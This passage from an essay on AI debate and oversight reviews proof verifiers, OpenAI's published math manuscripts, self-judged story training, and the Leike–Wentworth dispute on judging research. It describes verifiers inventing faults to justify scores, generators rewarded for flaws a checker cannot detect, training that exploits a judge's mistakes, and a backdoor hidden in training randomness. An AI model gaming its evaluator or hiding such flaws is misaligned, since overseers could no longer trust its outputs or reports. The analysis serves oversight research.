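This reward has a loophole. If an expert gave a proof 0.5, a verifier that also gave 0.5 earned full marks even if it had invented the faults it listed. Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a second check, which they call meta-verification. Experts rated the verifier's written analyses, and another model learned from those ratings to judge whether the listed faults existed and justified the score. The verifier's reward then became the product of the two:

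verifier reward = score reward × quality of the analysis

A third factor only enforced the output format. With the new reward, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. The verifier had therefore been citing nonexistent faults to support some correct scores, and training could reduce this. The result is encouraging for the second condition, but the quality ratings came from the meta-verifier, which is itself a model.

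Shao and colleagues also say that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, and that models need fewer examples to learn it. Debate relies on the same asymmetry between the critic and the judge. Shao and colleagues used this asymmetry to grade proofs without human markers. For each new proof, the verifier wrote many analyses, and the meta-verifier voted on whether the faults they reported were genuine. If the vote upheld enough of the lowest-scoring analyses, the proof received their score. If no analysis turned up a genuine fault, the proof counted as correct. This procedure replaced the experts entirely in the last two rounds of training, and in spot checks its results agreed well with expert judgement.

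The procedure's weakness is that it treats a proof as correct if no fault is detected. Repeating the check helps only with flaws that the verifier can sometimes detect. Shao and colleagues' most thorough search stops when a proof passes 64 checks. If each check has an independent 10% chance of detecting a flaw, the flaw survives all 64 only about once in 850 cases. If the verifier cannot detect that kind of flaw at all, the flaw survives every time, and training then rewards the generator for the flawed proof.

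Some of the results are vulnerable to this problem. Shao and colleagues used their own verifier to score both the comparison in which their model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experiment in which proofs improved after the model criticised and revised them. We would expect a generator trained to score well on that verifier to do well in both.

The competition results are stronger evidence because experts marked the proofs. The model solved five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. The fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and where a proof fell short, the model had usually identified the real fault itself. So the trained verifier's judgments tracked whether proofs were correct on these problems. Before the generator received this training,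 it tended to call its own proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws.

The experts could mark those proofs with confidence because competition problems have known solutions and use methods that many mathematicians have mastered. Research problems often have neither advantage.

### How far anyone has checked OpenAI's manuscripts

First Proof, a small trial in February 2026, consisted of ten research-level problems that their authors had already solved. OpenAI attempted all ten with an internal model and noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after feedback from experts, the company considered at least five attempts likely to be correct. By then, experts had rejected another attempt that OpenAI had been confident in and were still examining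 several more.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published the results it thought significant enough. It had consulted an advisory group of mathematicians, but the group has not endorsed the findings.

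The most reliable way to check these manuscripts is by computer. Mathematicians can write a proof in a language called Lean so that a program can confirm every step, which removes the need to debate those steps. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version.

People still have to confirm that the Lean code proves what the manuscript claims. In September, OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later showed that the Lean proof does not match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* adds that Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different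 proofs. If so, the proof that readers have been studying is not the one the computer verified. The same article reports that OpenAI is withholding a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, while a committee of five physicists decides whether they believe it.

There is little evidence about the rest of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports the first correction. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on, and that OpenAI revised another 14. Fakti.bg cites OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the errors, while Infobae credits outside experts.

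Of the 722 manuscripts, 17 (2.4%) had been changed or withdrawn, but that counts only those in which someone had found a problem by then. The share would also be low if few people were looking, as would the rate at which a company undoes its code changes. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the majority that had no Lean proofs.

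Debate works best on flaws like sign errors, which another mathematician can confirm quickly once a critic points to the line. It works less well on unreadable manuscripts. In ACS Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that he couldn't tell whether it was right. The same writer asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the prominent results and got the reply that it was "a serious hallucination". Without a Lean proof or an expert's verdict, nobody can tell whether the mistake is in that reply or in the other model's result.

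### Stories that a model chooses for itself

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can pick out its better stories, even though fiction has no steps to check. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two small open models from Alibaba, each wrote N stories for a prompt. Each model then compared its own stories in pairs and kept the one that won most often. GPT-5.2 compared the chosen story with others, and the paper treated GPT-5.2's verdict as correct.

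The chosen stories won more than half of these comparisons from N = 2 up. The win rate rose with N, and the 8B model had the higher win rate at every N. Motwani and colleagues conclude that the gap exists in creative writing and grows with model size. But two sizes from one family are very little evidence for a trend, and both results depend on GPT-5.2's judgments of the stories.

Their own mathematics gives another reason for caution. For a choice between two stories, they show that the gap is a product:

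gap = μ · ν

Here μ is the average difference in quality between two stories from the same model, and ν is the judge's skill, or how much more often than chance it picks the better story, with more weight on pairs that differ more in quality. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, two stories differ by 0.10 on average, and the model picks the better one 70% of the time, whatever the size of the difference. The gap is then 0.10 × (0.70 − 0.50), or 0.02. If the average difference doubled, the gap would double too, even if the model judged no better. The 8B model's larger gap may therefore reflect better judgement, more variable writing or both, and the win rates aren't enough to tell which.

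The product also shows how a gap can disappear. The model's stories may become equally good, or the judge may lose the ability to rank them. ν may also turn negative, meaning the judge prefers the worse stories on average. Motwani and colleagues point out that this can happen when training steers the writer towards exploiting the judge's mistakes, as a dishonest debater would.

They got a similar result when they trained Qwen3-4B against a fixed rubric, a list of criteria that a judge uses for scoring. The score rose almost to its maximum, but GPT-5.2's preference for the trained model's stories over the untrained model's did not increase consistently. Some stories became repetitive, and a few contained stray words in other languages. In a separate test with one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after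 about 100 training steps and then declined.

To keep the model from exploiting the target, the researchers changed it during training. A frozen copy of the original model compared pairs of stories, at first on one criterion. Every 100 steps, the researchers added another criterion and gave it half the weight. Three professional annotators then compared stories from before and after the training, 500 pairs each, and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of comparisons, while random choices would produce 25% agreement.

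This human result is better evidence than the best-of-N curves, although it measures improvement after training rather than the gap itself. For an idealised version of the training, Motwani and colleagues prove that one small step improves average quality in proportion to the gap. If the frozen copy's preferences had been unrelated to quality, training on them should not have produced stories that people liked better. However, people wrote the criteria, so the copy had human guidance on what makes a story good. The improvement also grew with model size, over a wider range of sizes than the gap measurement covered. GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model over the untrained one 54.6% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 75.2% at 14 billion.

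Such results depend on the judge and the form of the question. On another writing benchmark, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored the trained 4B model's stories higher than the original model's. Claude 4.5 Opus scored the trained model's stories slightly lower, at 40.0 compared with 40.8 out of 100, but chose them in 59.2% of direct comparisons.

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), by West and colleagues, describes the opposite pattern. Models at the time often matched or surpassed people at producing text and images, but did worse than people at choosing the right answer from several options or answering questions about what they had just produced. This doesn't directly contradict the story experiment, because West and colleagues compared models with people, while Motwani and colleagues compared a model's choices with its own average. A model can be a worse critic than a person and still improve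 its stories by choosing among them. The older finding is still a reason not to assume that a model that writes fluently understands its own text well enough to criticise it, though the models tested are now several generations old.

### Health advice

Health advice is easier to check than fiction because parts of a good answer are factual. Motwani and colleagues repeated their training on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria for grading replies. The score rose by 14.6% on the full set and by 25.4% on a subset whose criteria several medical professionals had confirmed.

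These figures show that training on the model's own judgements helped, but nobody measured how well the model could pick the better of its own replies. The experiment's comparison of two judging methods is more useful here. On fiction, asking the judge which of two stories was better worked much better than asking it for a score. On health questions, scores did almost as well as comparisons (13.4% against 14.6% on the full set). Motwani and colleagues explain the difference by saying that a judge can check directly whether a reply lists a treatment's side effects, but has no fixed standard for deciding whether a plot has a clear structure.

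This suggests that a debate about medical advice should break the advice into specific criteria the judge can check. For example, a critic that says "the reply does not mention that this drug is dangerous in pregnancy" gives the judge a claim to look up. This approach misses anything the criteria omit, such as whether the advice suits the particular patient.

### Research results and their original authors

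The best judges of a research result may be people who have already worked on the question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) used such judges. AI agents worked on two unpublished research questions in machine learning and did all the engineering themselves. The researchers who had originally studied those questions then assessed both results and rejected them.

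Two cases can't establish a success rate, and the authors may have favoured their own approach to the question. But the cases show that completing the engineering, which is comparatively easy to check, doesn't guarantee a result that an expert accepts. A judge who could only confirm that the code ran would have missed the experts' objections. The study also doesn't show how well someone less familiar with the questions would have judged the same work, and a debate judge would usually be in that position.

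Some research has no standard to judge it by. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, distinguish two difficulties in evaluating research. In the first, the standard is clear but the result takes a long time, as when a drug candidate needs years of trials. In the second, a new concept is valuable because it lets people ask questions they could not ask without it. They argue that later theories and experiments showed the value of entropy and the gene, and that an evaluator at the time could not have measured it.

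This argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, but it identifies a limit on what debate could do. When the verdict will only come later, debaters can still examine the evidence and reasoning available now. But when the dispute is about whether to adopt a new concept, an honest critic may have no flaw to point to and an honest defender no proof to offer, so the judge's existing preferences would decide the winner.

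### Leike and Wentworth on judging research

The dispute about research matters most for alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Leike (2022), then at OpenAI, proposed in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that AI systems produce most of this research while people concentrate on evaluating it. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, replies that judging expert work requires expertise, because the hard part is knowing what to look for.

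Leike's best argument compares the effort of producing work with the effort of judging it. A NeurIPS conference paper takes at least a thousand hours to write, he estimates, and four reviewers spend about twelve hours on it in total, yet two committees agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time. Employers likewise judge their staff's work in a small fraction of the time it takes to do. He also argues that the opposite view has an implausible consequence. If alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it again. His plan also doesn't require people to judge everything, since they can discard whatever they can't evaluate rigorously.

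Wentworth's objection applies even when checking is quick. An expert may need only a minute to see that a study lacks a crucial control, but only after years of learning which controls matter. Someone without that knowledge would think the study was fine and wouldn't notice any difficulty in evaluating it. This undermines the plan to discard whatever people can't evaluate, because they would have to know when they had failed to evaluate something.

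Leike's own examples support this point. He notes that shops are full of low-quality nutritional supplements because buyers have no laboratory to test them. He also describes how someone who controls only the randomness during training could plant a hidden backdoor in a model. A reviewer who doesn't know that this is possible would read the training code and approve it. Leike uses this case to warn about adversarial work, which he expects to be much harder to evaluate than honest work, but the reviewer also misses the backdoor because they don't know what to look for.

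The conference figures support Leike less than they seem to. He adds that the committees agreed 94% of the time about which papers deserved a talk or other special attention. But so few papers received it that two committees choosing at random, at the rates in the 2021 experiment, would also agree about 94% of the time. The committees did agree more often than chance on acceptance, so reviewers extract some signal in twelve hours. But the twelve hours don't include the reviewers' training. The comparison shows that experts judge papers faster than experts write them, which Wentworth can accept.

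The evidence from proofs is also split. Models marked steps better than they wrote them, as Leike would predict, and Shao and colleagues widened this advantage with training. But verifiers that were poor at solving problems also tended to be poor at checking them, and the errors that Seed-OSS-36B accepted were a missing case and a missing justification. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the original researchers rejected both results. This fits either view, because evaluation was possible but the people who managed it had done the research themselves.

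Debate is a possible answer to Wentworth, since a critic can tell the judge what to look for. A judge who has never heard of backdoors hidden in randomness could learn of them from the critic and ask for a test. The sign error in OpenAI's manuscripts and the reported faults in Shao and colleagues' training suggest that confirming a stated flaw takes less skill than finding it. But experts, or models that had learned from them, confirmed those flaws. If the coder replies that the randomness is harmless, a judge without the relevant knowledge has to choose between two specialists, unless the debaters can reduce the disagreement to something the judge can observe.

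An experiment would often settle such a disagreement, but Leike points out that people can't safely run code that may contain an attack. He says writing the program again could then be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it, which would reverse the evaluator's usual advantage.

Leike's argument that human research would face the same trouble has some force, because scientists do convince one another. But they are least successful at it in the work that is hardest to test. Leike says that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any given piece of conceptual work is real progress. These experts can read the whole argument and question its author, and most authors are trying to be right. A debate judge would face the same question with less knowledge, and the debaters would be trying to win.
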